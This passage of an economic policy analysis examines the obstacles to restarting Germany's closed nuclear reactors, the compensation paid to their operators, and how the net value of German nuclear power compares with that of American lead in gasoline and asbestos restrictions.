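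The CDU/CSU and the AfD, whose leaders call the nuclear exit a mistake, together hold 360 of the 630 seats in the Bundestag, enough to change the law. But the CDU/CSU refuses to cooperate with the AfD, and working with it would almost certainly end the CDU/CSU's coalition with the SPD. Every party except the AfD either opposes nuclear power or is unwilling to act, so the AfD's support has not brought a restart any closer.

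Voters are unhappy about energy prices. After the CDU did badly in state elections in September 2026, Merz renewed an old promise to cut the tax on electricity. In November the coalition agreed to lower it to the European minimum for all consumers until the end of 2027, at a cost of €5.4 billion, as reported in the Süddeutsche Zeitung's *Liveblog zur Bundesregierung*. The coalition is also planning new gas plants, and Merz wants Germany to lead in nuclear fusion, which does not yet produce electricity commercially. ntv's *Reiches Fachleute zweifeln offenbar an Mini-AKW* (2026) reported in September that specialists in the economy ministry doubted that small fission reactors were ready for the market.

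In November 2026, Graichen told a panel that Germany would have had more electricity, at relatively low cost, if the plants had kept running after 2023, according to Világgazdaság. This was a significant concession to critics of the exit, because Graichen had worked against a long extension. But he was talking about reactors that still had their staff, licences and all their parts, so his remark is little guide to the cost of reopening them now. Euronews' *Kernenergie als Lösung* (2026) reported that the think tank R21 also called for a larger role for nuclear power that month.

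### Why a closed reactor is hard to reopen

A reactor's owner cannot restart it without a change in the law. The Atomic Energy Act ended each plant's right to generate electricity on a fixed date, and since 2002 it has also forbidden licences for new commercial reactors. The environmental group Bund Naturschutz notes that a plant needs a new licence once the authorities have approved its dismantling. The nuclear industry group KernD also interpreted the law in 2022 to mean that the old operating licence lasted only until that approval. Parliament would therefore have to restore the right to generate and create a way to license a partly dismantled plant.

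German law now discourages keeping the plants in reserve. Owners used to be allowed to seal a reactor and wait decades before dismantling it. Parliament removed this option, and Bund Naturschutz says that owners must now begin dismantling as soon as they have permission. Under the 2017 financial settlement, owners pay for dismantling while a public fund takes care of the waste. An idle plant costs its owner money every year, so the owner has a reason to finish dismantling quickly.

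Dismantling is under way at Isar 2 in Bavaria, one of the last three plants to close. PreussenElektra, a subsidiary of the energy company E.ON, received its first dismantling permit in March 2024. In October 2026 it received the last one it needed, which covers the reactor vessel and the concrete shield around it. Workers were already cutting up the equipment inside the vessel and preparing to remove the steam generators, according to Antenne Bayern's *Der Rückbau von Isar und die Frage*. The company expects to finish in 2040.

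Other sites have lost larger structures. Demolition crews blew up Philippsburg's cooling towers in 2020. Six years later, in July 2026, two members of Baden-Württemberg's state parliament asked the state government to work for the reopening of Philippsburg 2 and Neckarwestheim 2 (Rothweiler and Boutakoglou, 2026, *Stopp des Rückbaus und anschließende Wiederinbetriebnahme der Kernkraftwerke*).

Trained workers are also becoming scarce. The average employee at PreussenElektra is 50 years old, and the company expects to run short of specialists within a few years, even to dismantle its plants. Fuel is less of an obstacle than it was in 2022, when it was unclear whether it could arrive within months. If a restart takes years, the owner has time to order it.

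The lack of willing owners may be the most serious obstacle. PreussenElektra has started preparing land beside Isar for a large battery, and its chief executive, Guido Knott, has suggested data centres or a fusion project for the site. E.ON and RWE, another former operator, together own a third of the uranium enrichment company Urenco. taz's *Ausstieg aus dem Atomausstieg* (2026) describes the stake as useless to them since the nuclear exit. Deutschlandfunk's *Bund will nach Medienberichten bei Atomfirma Urenco einsteigen* (2026) cites media reports that the federal government wants to buy it, partly for military reasons, though the economy ministry would not comment.

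The companies that lobbied for the 2010 extension now stay out of the debate, unlike lead and asbestos manufacturers, who fought for their products as long as they could still sell them. As a result, the nuclear exit has faced less commercial pressure since 2023 than the price of electricity would suggest. Industrial customers would like cheaper power, but they can seek it in other ways, such as asking for lower taxes.

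### The case for a restart

In June 2026 a group of former plant managers and nuclear engineers, including former heads of the Emsland, Biblis and Philippsburg plants, wrote to Merz that reopening the most recently closed reactors was technically feasible and sensible. They argued that the sites, buildings and many components still existed, and that engineers could draw on experience from similar plants abroad, such as those in Spain and Switzerland. According to World Nuclear News, they asked the government to stop dismantling, amend the Atomic Energy Act and encourage investment. They conceded that the operators had "no interest in resuming reactor operation" under current rules, but claimed that only the law was holding back other investors.

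They based their technical case on a new report by the Radiant Energy Group, a consultancy, and Nuklearia, a German pro-nuclear association. It concludes that up to 14 reactors could run again, some with higher output than before, and that investors would pay for the work without subsidies. It assumes that dismantling stops and preparations begin in January 2027. AfD members Schmidt, Holm and colleagues (2026) also use Radiant's figures in a list of questions to the government, *Aktueller Stand des Rückbaus deutscher Kernkraftwerke*. They cite an investment of about €19 billion for 12 gigawatts, and an electricity cost of €33 to €46 per megawatt-hour if investors require a return of 7.38% a year.

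Twelve gigawatts is roughly nine large reactors, so each would cost about €2.1 billion. That falls within KernD's estimate of €1 billion to €3 billion per plant, which another Bundestag committee report cites. The association says in *Electricity base load security, competitive electricity prices and independence* that up to six plants could return within three to five years and produce about 65 terawatt-hours a year, or 13% of the demand it gives for 2024. But KernD is less confident than Radiant about private funding and suggests that the state might take a share in the company that runs the plants.

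The cost of electricity from restarted reactors depends heavily on the construction cost. By a rough calculation, 12 gigawatts of reactors running 90% of the time would produce about 95 terawatt-hours a year. Repaying €19 billion over 30 years at 7.38% would take about €1.6 billion a year, or €17 per megawatt-hour. Fuel, staff and maintenance would account for the rest of Radiant's estimate. If the work cost twice as much, the total would rise to about €50 to €63 per megawatt-hour, before any interest during delays. The Greens told the economic committee in April that nuclear electricity costs $100 to $180 per megawatt-hour. The estimates differ so much partly because Radiant assumes that owners can repair existing plants, while the Greens think a restart would amount to building new ones.

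The Greens also call Radiant's work pseudo-scientific and say it relies on newspaper articles and anonymous statements. Both Radiant and the Greens have an obvious interest in the answer, so an inspection of each plant by someone without a stake in the result would be more useful. In July 2026, the AfD asked the government which reactor vessels, steam generators and turbines were still intact at each site.

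Bund Naturschutz, which opposes a restart, estimates that replacing the missing components would take three to five years and cost up to €1 billion. KernD's own figures are at least as high, so the disagreement is more about licensing than about equipment. The Left told the committee that GRS, Germany's main expert organisation on reactor safety, expects a restart to take 15 to 20 years. A restart would then take about as long as dismantling the plants, and no government could expect to benefit from it until several elections later.

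The optimistic estimates become harder to defend with each month of dismantling. Radiant says that even plants in a more advanced state of dismantling could return to service, but a later restart would mean replacing more parts. PreussenElektra now has permission to remove the reactor vessel at Isar 2.

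## What did payments to owners achieve?

A government that shuts down a profitable business can compensate the owners with cash or with time to earn back what they invested. It can also issue rights that owners may sell to one another, so that a company with no use for its share still gets something for it, or take over a liability, such as the duty to store waste. Only cash appears in the budget straight away. If owners get extra time, people living near a plant bear its risks for longer, and a government that takes over a liability may not learn for decades how much it will have to pay. Germany used all of these methods with the owners of its nuclear plants.

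### Allowances of electricity

The agreement of 2000 gave each reactor an allowance of electricity it could still produce from 1 January 2000. A reactor had no fixed closing date but had to close once it used up its allowance. Its owner could transfer allowance from an older plant to a newer one. A large German reactor produces about 11 terawatt-hours a year. If a company moved 22 terawatt-hours of allowance from an older reactor of that size to a newer one, the older reactor would close two years earlier, the newer one would run two years longer, and the total allowance would stay the same.

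The allowances compensated the operators for losing the right to run their plants indefinitely, as the Federal Constitutional Court later explained in *The Thirteenth Amendment to the Atomic Energy Act* (2016), its press release on the 2011 exit law. RWE received an allowance for Mülheim-Kärlich, a plant that no longer ran, in return for agreeing to drop a lawsuit against the state of Rhineland-Palatinate and withdraw a licence application. RWE could generate that electricity only in its other reactors.

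This form of compensation cost the state no money. But because the allowances never expired, owners could hold on to them and hope for a friendlier government. The owners of Krümmel and Brunsbüttel, which hardly ran after 2007, kept their allowances.

In 2011 parliament cancelled the extra electricity it had granted the year before and gave each reactor a closing date. It left the 2002 allowances in place, but some owners could no longer use them up. A reactor with 55 terawatt-hours left and three years to run could produce only 33. Its owner had to use the other 22 in another reactor or sell them, and after 2022 they would be worthless. E.ON had enough newer reactors to use its share. Vattenfall, a Swedish state company, had mainly Krümmel and Brunsbüttel, which had to close at once, and a minority share in a third plant, Brokdorf. RWE could not use all of the Mülheim-Kärlich allowance either.

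### What the Constitutional Court decided

E.ON, RWE and Vattenfall took the 2011 law to the Constitutional Court. Clean Energy Wire, a news service, cited a newspaper report that put their compensation claims at about €19 billion. None of them challenged the original 2002 decision to end nuclear power. Vattenfall stressed that it objected to closing plants without compensation, not to Germany's change of energy policy.

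The *Judgment of the First Senate of 6 December 2016* upheld most of the law. The court held that the closures were not an expropriation, which would have required compensation, because neither the state nor anyone else acquired the plants. It found that Parliament had only limited how the owners could use them, and had wide freedom to do so because the technology was so risky. Parliament could even respond to Fukushima without new evidence of danger, because the public's view of the risk had changed.

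The companies had no right to payment for the extra operating years granted in 2010, which averaged twelve per reactor. The court reasoned that politicians had granted these years as a policy choice, whereas the 2002 allowances made up for a loss. The companies had also had only a few months to rely on the extra years. At the price the government later paid for other unused electricity, twelve years of output from one large reactor would have cost about €4.4 billion, without discounting future income.

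The court did find two faults. The closing dates stopped RWE and Vattenfall from using a substantial part of their 2002 allowances, and it was unreasonable to make the companies depend on selling the unused part to competitors. Parliament had also offered nothing for investments that companies made between the extension in late 2010 and its suspension in March 2011. The court left the closing dates in force in the meantime and gave parliament until 30 June 2018 to correct both faults, by paying compensation or, for the unused allowances, by letting some plants run longer.

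According to the court, parliament could have avoided the problem with the allowances by closing the reactors in a different order, without changing the final date. If so, most of the money the state eventually paid resulted from a badly designed timetable.

### The failed law of 2018

Parliament's first correction was much less generous. According to the Kluwer Arbitration Blog, Vattenfall could claim compensation only if it had first tried in good faith to sell its spare electricity at a reasonable price. The law also limited the claim to two thirds of Brunsbüttel's unused allowance and half of Krümmel's, in line with Vattenfall's shares in the plants. World Nuclear News, in *Germany agrees compensation for nuclear phaseout*, put the expected cost at up to €1 billion and reported that the companies would learn the exact amounts only in 2023.

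Tradable rights are worth little to an owner who must sell by a deadline and has only one serious buyer. Vattenfall's main potential buyer was E.ON. Vattenfall later complained that E.ON could largely set the price, and that the €27.83 per megawatt-hour they had agreed on was too low.

The law never took effect. Parliament had made it conditional on the European Commission either approving it or giving binding confirmation that it needed no approval. A Commission department sent an informal letter, and the German environment ministry announced that this was enough. The Constitutional Court disagreed in its *Order of the First Senate of 29 September 2020*. It added that the law would have been inadequate even if it had taken effect, so parliament still had to correct the faults the court had found in 2016.

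### Vattenfall's international claim

Vattenfall was also pursuing an arbitration claim against Germany at the World Bank's centre for investment disputes in Washington. The claim relied on the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects foreign investors in energy, so E.ON and RWE, as German companies, could not use it against their own government. Germany argued that European Union law barred a company from one member state from bringing such a claim against the government of another.

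The tribunal never ruled on whether the exit had broken the treaty. After the 2016 judgment, Vattenfall expected a decision by the following summer, but the case was still undecided in March 2021, when the two sides suspended it as part of a wider settlement. The claim may have put pressure on the government to settle, but it does not seem to have got Vattenfall special terms, since RWE received the same price for its unused electricity.

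### The settlement of 2021

The government and the four operators signed a contract on 25 March 2021. The environment ministry's summary, *Wesentliche Ergebnisse der Gespräche mit den EVU*, divides the payments as follows, in millions of euros:

| Company | Unusable electricity | Devalued investments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vattenfall | 1,425 | 0 | 1,425 |
| RWE | 860 | 20 | 880 |
| EnBW | 0 | 80 | 80 |
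| E.ON (PreussenElektra) | 0 | 42.5 | 42.5 |
| All four | 2,285 | 142.5 | 2,427.5 |

*Öffentlich-rechtlicher Vertrag über die Zahlung eines finanziellen Ausgleichs aufgrund des beschleunigten Atomausstiegs* (Bundestag, 2021) sets compensation at €33.22 per megawatt-hour. RWE was due €860 million for 25.9 terawatt-hours that it could not use. Vattenfall's share of the Krümmel and Brunsbüttel allowances came to 51.5 terawatt-hours, of which only 3.1 went to Brokdorf for its own use. The state paid €1,175 million for 35.4 terawatt-hours of the rest. E.ON bought the other 13 at €13.92 per megawatt-hour, and the state paid Vattenfall the difference of €19.30 per megawatt-hour, or another €251 million.

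In return, the companies gave up their lawsuits, the arbitration and any future claims over the 2011 law. A company that broke this promise would have to return its payment with interest. Vattenfall's chief executive, Anna Borg, called the deal "acceptable" and welcomed the end of years of costly disputes, S&P Global reported.

The total was about an eighth of the reported €19 billion in claims, but more than twice what the government had expected to pay under the 2018 law. The companies gained a lot by going back to court, though the payments also had to cover any interest they were owed since 2011.

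Irrek (2021) objected that the state apparently paid for the unused electricity whether or not Krümmel and Brunsbüttel could have produced it safely. The objection is reasonable, given how long both plants had been shut down. But other reactors could use a plant's allowance. Between July 2019 and January 2021, Krümmel's owners transferred 39 terawatt-hours to three newer plants, enough to run a large reactor for about three and a half years. The allowances therefore clearly had some value elsewhere. It is less clear whether Vattenfall could have sold all of its allowances before the last plants closed, or would have received €33.22 per megawatt-hour for them.

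### Taking over the waste

The state had already relieved the operators of a much larger and less certain cost. In July 2017 they paid about €24.1 billion into a public fund, KENFO, and the federal government took over responsibility for storing their radioactive waste. The operators still had to dismantle the plants. The payment consisted of a basic contribution of about €17.9 billion and a premium of roughly 35%, or €6.2 billion, for the risk that storage would cost more than expected.

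The fund invests the money and each year repays the government's storage costs, which totalled €3.6 billion between 2017 and 2023. It is supposed to last until the end of the century without further contributions. If it runs out, taxpayers will have to pay.

Awawda and Wimmers (2024), in *A Scenario-Based Assessment of the German Nuclear Waste Fund KENFO’s Long-Term Funding Adequacy*, think this is likely. Germany originally planned to choose a permanent site for its most dangerous waste by 2031, but the responsible federal company now expects to do so between 2046 and 2068. Awawda and Wimmers modelled seven possible schedules and found that the fund's target return of 3.7% a year was too low for all of them, even if the site were chosen on time. They estimated that the government would need to add as much as €31 billion immediately. Their estimate is uncertain because no country yet has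 a fully operating repository for this kind of waste, so nobody knows what one costs. If the highest figure is right, the operators gained nearly thirteen times as much from being relieved of future waste costs as from the cash they received in 2021.

Other countries leave more of this risk with the owners. Switzerland reviews its cost estimates every five years and adjusts what its operators pay, while Germany has no such mechanism.

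The operators would have had to deal with their waste even if the plants had stayed open, so the waste fund was not strictly compensation for the exit. The state also wanted to secure the money in case an operator could not pay later. Still, the fund was a valuable concession, and some members of parliament wanted the companies to drop their compensation lawsuits in return. The economy minister, Sigmar Gabriel, doubted that the government could achieve this, according to Clean Energy Wire's *German Bundestag passes nuclear clean-up bill*. The large compensation cases continued for another four years.

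### Did compensation make the exit last?

The payments came too late to explain why parliament chose in 2011 to close the plants, or why that decision survived its first ten years. Eleven of the seventeen reactors had already closed when the companies signed the settlement. The phase-out was also in little legal danger without the settlement. The Constitutional Court had approved the closures in principle and said the law's faults affected "only marginal parts" of it. According to Clean Energy Wire, the three ministries that negotiated the settlement said it had ["no consequences for the nuclear phase-out"].

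The settlement may have helped to protect the exit. The court had allowed parliament to compensate the companies for lost electricity by extending reactors' operating lives, and the gas crisis of 2022 would have been an obvious time to propose this. By then the state had already paid for the electricity, and the companies had promised not to transfer their allowances for it to other reactors. But the settlement didn't prevent parliament from extending the reactors' lives, which it did for three and a half months. The operators had little interest in a long extension, probably more because they had long been preparing to close than because of the payments.

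The 2002 allowances did more to win the companies' consent. They gave the companies roughly 32 years of operation per reactor, which was enough for them to sign an agreement, and Schröder's government avoided the compensation lawsuits it had feared. Even when the companies sued over the 2011 law, they accepted that the 2002 law had already limited their right to produce electricity.

Although the companies had signed, they still campaigned for the 2010 extension. The allowances therefore protected the phase-out from legal challenges but not from lobbying. They also delayed most of the closures, which gave the companies time to find a government that would change the law.

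### Lead and asbestos

American refiners received tradable lead credits instead of cash. The credits had value only while the limits stayed in force, which gave a large part of the industry an interest in keeping the restriction. German reactor owners could also sell their allowances, but most of them stood to gain more from a repeal, which would have let them run their plants without any limit.

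The makers of tetraethyl lead received neither credits nor cash. Compensation might have weakened their opposition, but the restriction succeeded without it.

Asbestos manufacturers had to pay the people their product had injured. By the end of 2002, litigation over these injuries had cost roughly $70 billion in the United States, more than twenty times what Germany paid its nuclear operators. The American chlorine producers that still used asbestos in 2024 were given time to stop using it, but no cash. They had not signed an agreement in return, as the German operators had in 2001, and their trade associations sued anyway.

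## How much were the restricted products worth once substitutes are counted?

Credits, allowances and cash reduced some owners' losses, but those losses may have been small to begin with, because each restricted product had a substitute. Refiners could raise octane without lead, builders could reinforce cement with fibres other than asbestos, and Germany could replace nuclear power with coal, wind or imported electricity. If the substitutes were nearly as good, there was little demand for the restricted products themselves, and the fact that the restrictions held is poor evidence about whether they would hold for a technology with no substitute.

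The main objection to using the three cases against the demand-pull theory is that the restricted products may have been worth little more than their substitutes. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil concede that a technology with a good, cheap substitute is easy to constrain. In an online discussion of past bans, one commenter challenged others to name a technology that "spits out piles of gold", has been banned or seriously held back by regulation, and has no alternative offering at least 90% of its value without most of its harm.

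The 90% figure is arbitrary, but it makes the objection checkable. A restriction meets the challenge only if it meant losing more than a tenth of what the product was worth.

### The yearly calculation

The net value of a restricted product includes the cost of switching to its substitute. Factories pay that cost only once, while a ban costs something every year, so a yearly estimate should spread the switching cost over the life of the new equipment.

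Suppose a type of asbestos pipe is worth $100 million a year to the people who make and use it, and plastic pipe would be worth $94 million. Converting the factories would cost $20 million, or $1.6 million a year if the owners borrow at 5% and the new machines last 20 years. Adding this to the $6 million difference in value brings the total cost of a ban to $7.6 million a year. That is less than a tenth of the asbestos pipe's value, so this case fails the challenge.

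Gross value is hard to estimate because nobody knows what drivers would have paid for fuel that didn't knock if lead had been the only way to make it. An analyst can estimate net value directly, as the extra cost of getting the same result without the product. But the 90% test compares net value with gross value, so the analyst still needs a figure for gross value. The selling price is the easiest figure to find, but it is too low because many buyers would have paid more.

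The calculation deliberately leaves out damage to health because the demand-pull theory is about people who profit from a product or save money by using it, and they seldom pay for the harm.

The original estimates use prices from different years, so the figures below are in 2024 US dollars, except where a contract or forecast was in euros. American consumer prices slightly more than tripled between 1983 and 2024.

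### Lead

The best estimate for lead comes from *Costs and Benefits of Reducing Lead in Gasoline* (Schwartz, Pitcher and colleagues, 1985), the study behind the January 1986 limit. It estimated for the EPA the cost of cutting lead from 1.1 grams per leaded gallon to 0.1. Schwartz and colleagues used a computer model of American refineries that finds the cheapest way to make a given mix of fuels. They ran it under the old limit and the new one, and took the difference in cost. If the model overstated refineries' efficiency, it did so in both runs, so most of the error cancelled out.

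The extra cost of gasoline without lead was $1.9 billion in 1986, falling to $1.4 billion by 1992 because drivers were scrapping the cars that used leaded fuel anyway. Americans bought a little over 100 billion gallons of gasoline a year in the mid-1980s. If 40% of it was leaded, as in 1985, the extra cost was about 5 cents per leaded gallon, less than 2% of the pump price.

Schwartz and colleagues then estimated the benefits, assuming that the new limit would stop most drivers from putting leaded fuel in cars with catalytic converters. For 1986 they found:

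| Effect of the 0.1-gram limit | Billions of 2024 dollars | Who gains or pays |
|---|---|---|
| Higher refining costs | −1.9 | refiners, then buyers of leaded fuel |
| Less vehicle maintenance | +2.9 | vehicle owners |
| Better fuel economy | +0.6 | vehicle owners |
| Medical care and extra schooling for children | +1.9 | families, schools and insurers |
| Less of other exhaust pollutants | +0.7 | the general public |
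| Lower blood pressure in middle-aged men | +18.6 | the men and their families |

Vehicle owners would have saved about $3.5 billion on maintenance and fuel, far more than the extra refining cost. Lead and the chemicals that refiners added with it corroded exhaust systems and fouled spark plugs, which cost someone driving 10,000 miles a year about $54. Gasoline made by the processes that replaced lead also contained slightly more energy per gallon. On these figures, the last large amount of lead in American gasoline had a net commercial value of roughly minus $1.6 billion a year, excluding the harm to children's health.

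Some drivers kept buying leaded gasoline even though lead was costing them money. An EPA survey in 1983 found leaded fuel in about 15.5% of the vehicles that needed unleaded, although it ruined their catalytic converters. Leaded gasoline was cheaper at the pump, and drivers could see that price more easily than they could predict how long a spark plug would last. Demand therefore continued despite a good substitute, at least while the worse product had the lower price, contrary to what the objection assumes. So a restriction may have to withstand strong demand even for a product with no net value.

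Schwartz and colleagues expected the limit to keep 172,000 children below 25 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood in 1986, saving about $11,000 per child in treatment and remedial teaching. This estimate was cautious because it left out any lasting loss of intelligence and any benefit to children already below that level. The blood pressure estimate is much less certain. Most of it comes from avoiding 5,160 deaths in one year among white men aged 40 to 59, valued at about $3.2 million each, and the studies linking lead to blood pressure were so new that the EPA did not rely on them in setting the limit. Without the blood pressure benefits, the net benefit was still $4.1 billion. The EPA's review of fifteen such analyses found that the lead study had added more to net benefits than any of the others, by supporting a much stricter standard.

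An agency defending its own rule has reasons to find low costs and high benefits. But even if there had been no savings on maintenance and fuel, lead would have been worth only about 5 cents a gallon.

That figure reflects lead's value at a late date, since by 1985 most gasoline was unleaded and refiners could meet the new limit with equipment they already had, some of it bought because of earlier limits. In 1925, lead's value was almost nothing if alcohol is counted at Ford's price, but roughly 40 cents a gallon at Midgley's price, before subtracting the cost of the gasoline that the alcohol replaced.

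### Asbestos

No comparable model exists for asbestos, which was used in about 3,000 products. *Asbestos: Economic Assessment of Bans and Declining Production and Consumption* (Allen, Baez and colleagues, 2017) is the most ambitious attempt to measure what bans have cost. Economists at the consulting firm NERA wrote it with the European office of the World Health Organization (WHO). The WHO already recommended a ban before the study began.

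They collected data on the 67 countries that had banned asbestos wholly or partly by 2013 and tested whether the bans affected economic growth. They used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in growth in countries that adopted a ban with the change over the same years in countries that did not. This method accounts for lasting differences between countries and for events that affect all of them at once, such as a world recession. They tested for an effect in the year of the ban and up to five years later, for a permanent effect, and for an effect of production bans separately. They found no statistically significant change in any of these tests.

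This evidence is weaker than it sounds. Allen and colleagues warn that even large losses in communities that depend on asbestos might not show up in national figures. The estimated cost of the EPA's 1989 ban was too small for any comparison of growth rates to detect. The agency's 13-year estimate works out to $35 million to $62 million a year in dollars of the time, or about 0.001% of American output in 1989.

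Most countries banned asbestos after consumption had been falling for years, so the study mainly measured the loss of the remaining demand. It also counted partial bans, which put Russia, the largest producer, among the countries that had banned asbestos. Its main equation included asbestos consumption as a separate influence on growth, so if a ban hurt growth by reducing consumption, the equation could have attributed that harm to the fall in consumption instead of to the ban.

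Regional figures are more sensitive. Quebec's last two asbestos mines stopped work in 2011. Employment then fell from about 156,000 to 147,000 in one of the two regions where they operated, and from 226,000 to 219,000 in the other. By 2014 the first region had recovered completely and the second had regained more than half of its loss. The combined drop of 16,000 jobs seems too large for two mines, so other causes probably contributed, and nobody has studied how much the recovery owed to government aid or to people moving. In Brazil, construction grew faster than in the rest of the country in two of the states that banned asbestos and more slowly in two others. In a fifth, growth slowed for a time and then recovered.

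The prices of substitutes give a better idea of the net value. Allen and colleagues cite a calculation that replacing asbestos with a synthetic fibre would make cement roofing tiles in Vietnam 30% more expensive. A South African study put the difference at 10 to 50% for various products, and the World Bank put it at 10 to 15% for roof panels, partly offset by cheaper installation and waste disposal. If the asbestos product's price is taken as its value, most of these figures are at or above the 10% the challenge requires. South African companies that had switched to other fibres noticed the difference, because they still had to compete with asbestos cement from neighbouring countries.

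But roofing material is only part of the cost of a house, and in rich countries the extra expense seems to have faded. A German government institute found that the ban did not cause the economic harm people had feared, and that German makers of substitutes gained an advantage in foreign markets by starting early.

In 2024 dollars, the EPA's estimate for the 1989 ban comes to about $90 million to $160 million a year. Like the estimate for lead, it dates from the end of the product's life. A ban at the peak of asbestos use in 1973 would have cost far more. Americans used more than sixteen times as much asbestos that year as in 1990, and manufacturers had not yet developed many of the alternatives.

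### German nuclear power

Germany closed working reactors that their owners had already paid for, so each year of lost output was a real loss. Jarvis, Deschênes and Jha (2022) estimated its size in *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out*. They used hourly records of each power plant's output and machine learning to predict what the plants would have produced if the reactors closed after Fukushima had kept running. By comparing the predictions with the records, they found that the lost nuclear electricity was replaced mostly by coal, along with net imports.

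Jarvis and colleagues put the social cost of the nuclear closures at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, or roughly $4 billion to $11 billion in 2024 dollars if those are 2017 prices. More than half of it comes from early deaths caused by air pollution from the extra fossil fuel burned. The published range replaces an earlier draft's estimate of about $12 billion a year, with over 70% due to such deaths. They conclude that a policymaker would have to considerably overestimate the risk or cost of a nuclear accident to think the closures worthwhile.

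Most of the total comes from early deaths, which harm the public but are not a commercial loss. The net commercial value of the closed reactors was therefore at most about $2 billion to $5 billion a year.

The 2021 settlement allows a rough check, because the government paid owners €33.22 for each megawatt-hour they could no longer produce. A finished reactor is cheap to run, while the coal or gas plant that replaces it often costs nearly the market price to run, so the owner's lost margin is close to the whole country's loss. According to *Out of phase*, a summary from emLab, an environmental economics group at the University of California, Santa Barbara, the policy closed about 12 gigawatts, half of Germany's nuclear capacity. That capacity could produce roughly 95 terawatt-hours a year, worth about €3.1 billion at the settlement price, or $4 billion in 2024 dollars. The true figure is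 probably lower, because two of the reactors had hardly run for years and the settlement price may include interest, but the two methods still give similar answers.

Later studies differ on how long the damage lasted. Loiacono, Rizzo and Secomandi (2025), in *Nuclear phase-out*, compared Germany's carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels with those of a "synthetic" Germany, a weighted mix of other European countries with nuclear power whose emissions had matched Germany's before the phase-out. Germany emitted more than the synthetic version for about six years, but the gap began to narrow in 2017 and was gone by 2023 because renewable energy grew faster in Germany. An earlier study by Renuart and Li used the same method on total emissions up to 2019 and found no such recovery.

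Loiacono and colleagues show that Germany caught up with similar countries in cutting emissions, but the closures may still have kept its emissions higher than they would otherwise have been. If Germany would have built its wind and solar plants anyway, the reactors could have replaced more coal. If the nuclear exit won political support for renewables, it deserves some credit for them, but emissions data cannot establish whether it did. The method also assumes that Germany's decision did not affect emissions in the comparison countries. Germany bought more electricity from abroad, so some neighbours may have burned more fuel to supply it, which would make Germany look better by comparison.

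The later studies don't directly contradict the estimate of deaths, because they measured carbon dioxide and Jarvis and colleagues used data from the 2010s. But coal plants emit both carbon dioxide and the pollution that kills people nearby. If Germany now burns less coal, the yearly death toll has probably fallen too.

Economists also disagree about how much the phase-out affected electricity prices. One forecast that Loiacono and colleagues review expected wholesale prices to rise by €4 to €9 per megawatt-hour, and another expected a rise of 4 to 12%. Studies of actual prices found smaller effects, and one found none. Germany uses roughly 500 terawatt-hours a year, so an increase of €4 to €9 would cost customers €2 billion to €4.5 billion annually. Most of that money would go to the owners of other power plants, so it is largely a transfer between Germans. Adding it to the cost of replacing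 the reactors would count some of the loss twice.

### Losses to firms and losses to the public

A product's net value doesn't predict well how hard a company will fight a restriction, because the company cares about its own sales. When the EPA cut the limit on lead in leaded gasoline from 1.1 grams per gallon to 0.1, refiners paid about 5 cents more per gallon, but the makers of tetraethyl lead lost about nine tenths of their remaining American market. They would have lost the same sales if the substitute had cost refiners nothing extra.

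The Environmental Defense Fund (2011), a campaign group that supported the phase-out of lead, lists attempts by lead's sellers to reverse it in 1978, 1982 and 1985. By then, lead's net value was small or negative. Canada took France to the WTO over chrysotile even though French manufacturers had other fibres to use, because those fibres did not help Canadian mines. The objection that substitutes were available therefore overlooks part of the pressure that these restrictions survived. A good substitute gives customers less reason to oppose a restriction, which probably matters a great deal, but the producer has as much reason as before.

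Members of the public who lose from a restriction tend to lose small amounts, and many never find out. In *Effects on minority and low-income households of the EPA proposal to reduce leaded gasoline use*, Argonne National Laboratory found that among vehicle owners, poorer households and some minorities were more likely than average to own a vehicle that needed leaded fuel. They would pay more than their share of the extra refining cost, but at 5 cents a gallon, they were unlikely to hire a lobbyist to oppose the restriction.

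The people who gain are just as hard to organise. Allen and colleagues cite estimates that asbestos cancers cost the world's health systems $2.4 billion to $3.9 billion a year in roughly 2012 prices, or up to $5.3 billion in 2024 dollars. Most of the patients had breathed in the fibres decades earlier. In Germany the restriction itself harmed the public, but someone whose heart disease grew worse because a coal plant ran longer had no way of knowing the cause. The reactor owners, who knew exactly what they had lost, went to court and received €2.4 billion.

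Some of those owners also had other plants. RWE, for example, burned a lot of lignite, a cheap and dirty kind of coal, and earned more from that electricity whenever the loss of a reactor raised the market price. This offset part of its loss from the exit, so it had less reason to resist than its lost nuclear output would suggest.

### Which case comes closest to meeting the challenge?

Dividing the estimates by population allows for the different sizes of the two countries:

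| Restriction | Net commercial value per year, 2024 dollars | Per resident |
|---|---|---|
| US lead limit of 1986 | $1.9 billion, or less than zero after savings on maintenance and fuel | $8 at most |
| US asbestos ban of 1989, as planned | $90 million to $160 million | less than $1 |
| German reactors closed after Fukushima | at most $2 billion to $5 billion | at most $25 to $65 |

Germany gave up the most by far. It may also pass the 90% test if the market price of electricity is taken as its value. Wholesale power in Germany cost roughly €30 to €45 per megawatt-hour in most years from 2015 to 2020, and the settlement valued the owners' lost margin at €33.22 for each megawatt-hour. Even if the true loss was half that, it was more than a third of the price. Lead easily fails the test, and asbestos roofing in poorer countries is borderline.

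A defender of the demand-pull theory can fairly reply that the market price is the wrong total to measure against. Households and factories would have paid many times €45 rather than go without electricity, but they lost only a cheap way of making it. Measured against what electricity is worth to them, coal and imports replaced well over 90% of the benefit. The German restriction also met less resistance than its cost suggests, because by 2023 the owners had taken their compensation and did not want the plants back. The makers of lead additives resisted much harder, though their product was worth much less.

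All three restrictions left people with another way to get what the restricted products provided. Small aircraft are the closest thing to a test of whether a restriction would hold without a full substitute, but leaded aviation fuel, which still has no replacement that suits every engine, remains legal.

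## Which condition best explains why the restrictions lasted?

A condition that explains why restrictions lasted should be present where they held and missing or weaker where they failed. The existence of substitutes alone doesn't explain why these restrictions lasted. All three products had substitutes, but American manufacturers also had substitutes for asbestos in 1991, when a court struck down most of the EPA's ban.

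| Condition | Lead in American gasoline | Asbestos in Europe | Nuclear power in Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence of harm | Disputed in 1973, strong by 1983 | Very strong, from decades of deaths | Little from German plants; fear of a severe accident |
| Length of phase-out | 16 years from the first binding limit to the ban, though most lead was gone by 1986 | 5½ years under the EU law, after earlier national bans | 21 years from the first law, with a reversal in 2010 |
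| Compensation | Tradable credits for refiners, nothing for additive makers | Extra time for a few uses | Electricity allowances, then €2.4 billion in cash |
| Substitutes | Other refining methods, about 5 cents a gallon dearer | Other fibres, noticeably dearer for some products | Coal, imports and renewables, at a cost of billions a year |
| Incumbents | Car makers and large refiners came to favour limits; additive makers opposed them | Most of the market had gone; Canadian mines objected | Operators wanted longer lives in 2010 but not in 2022 |
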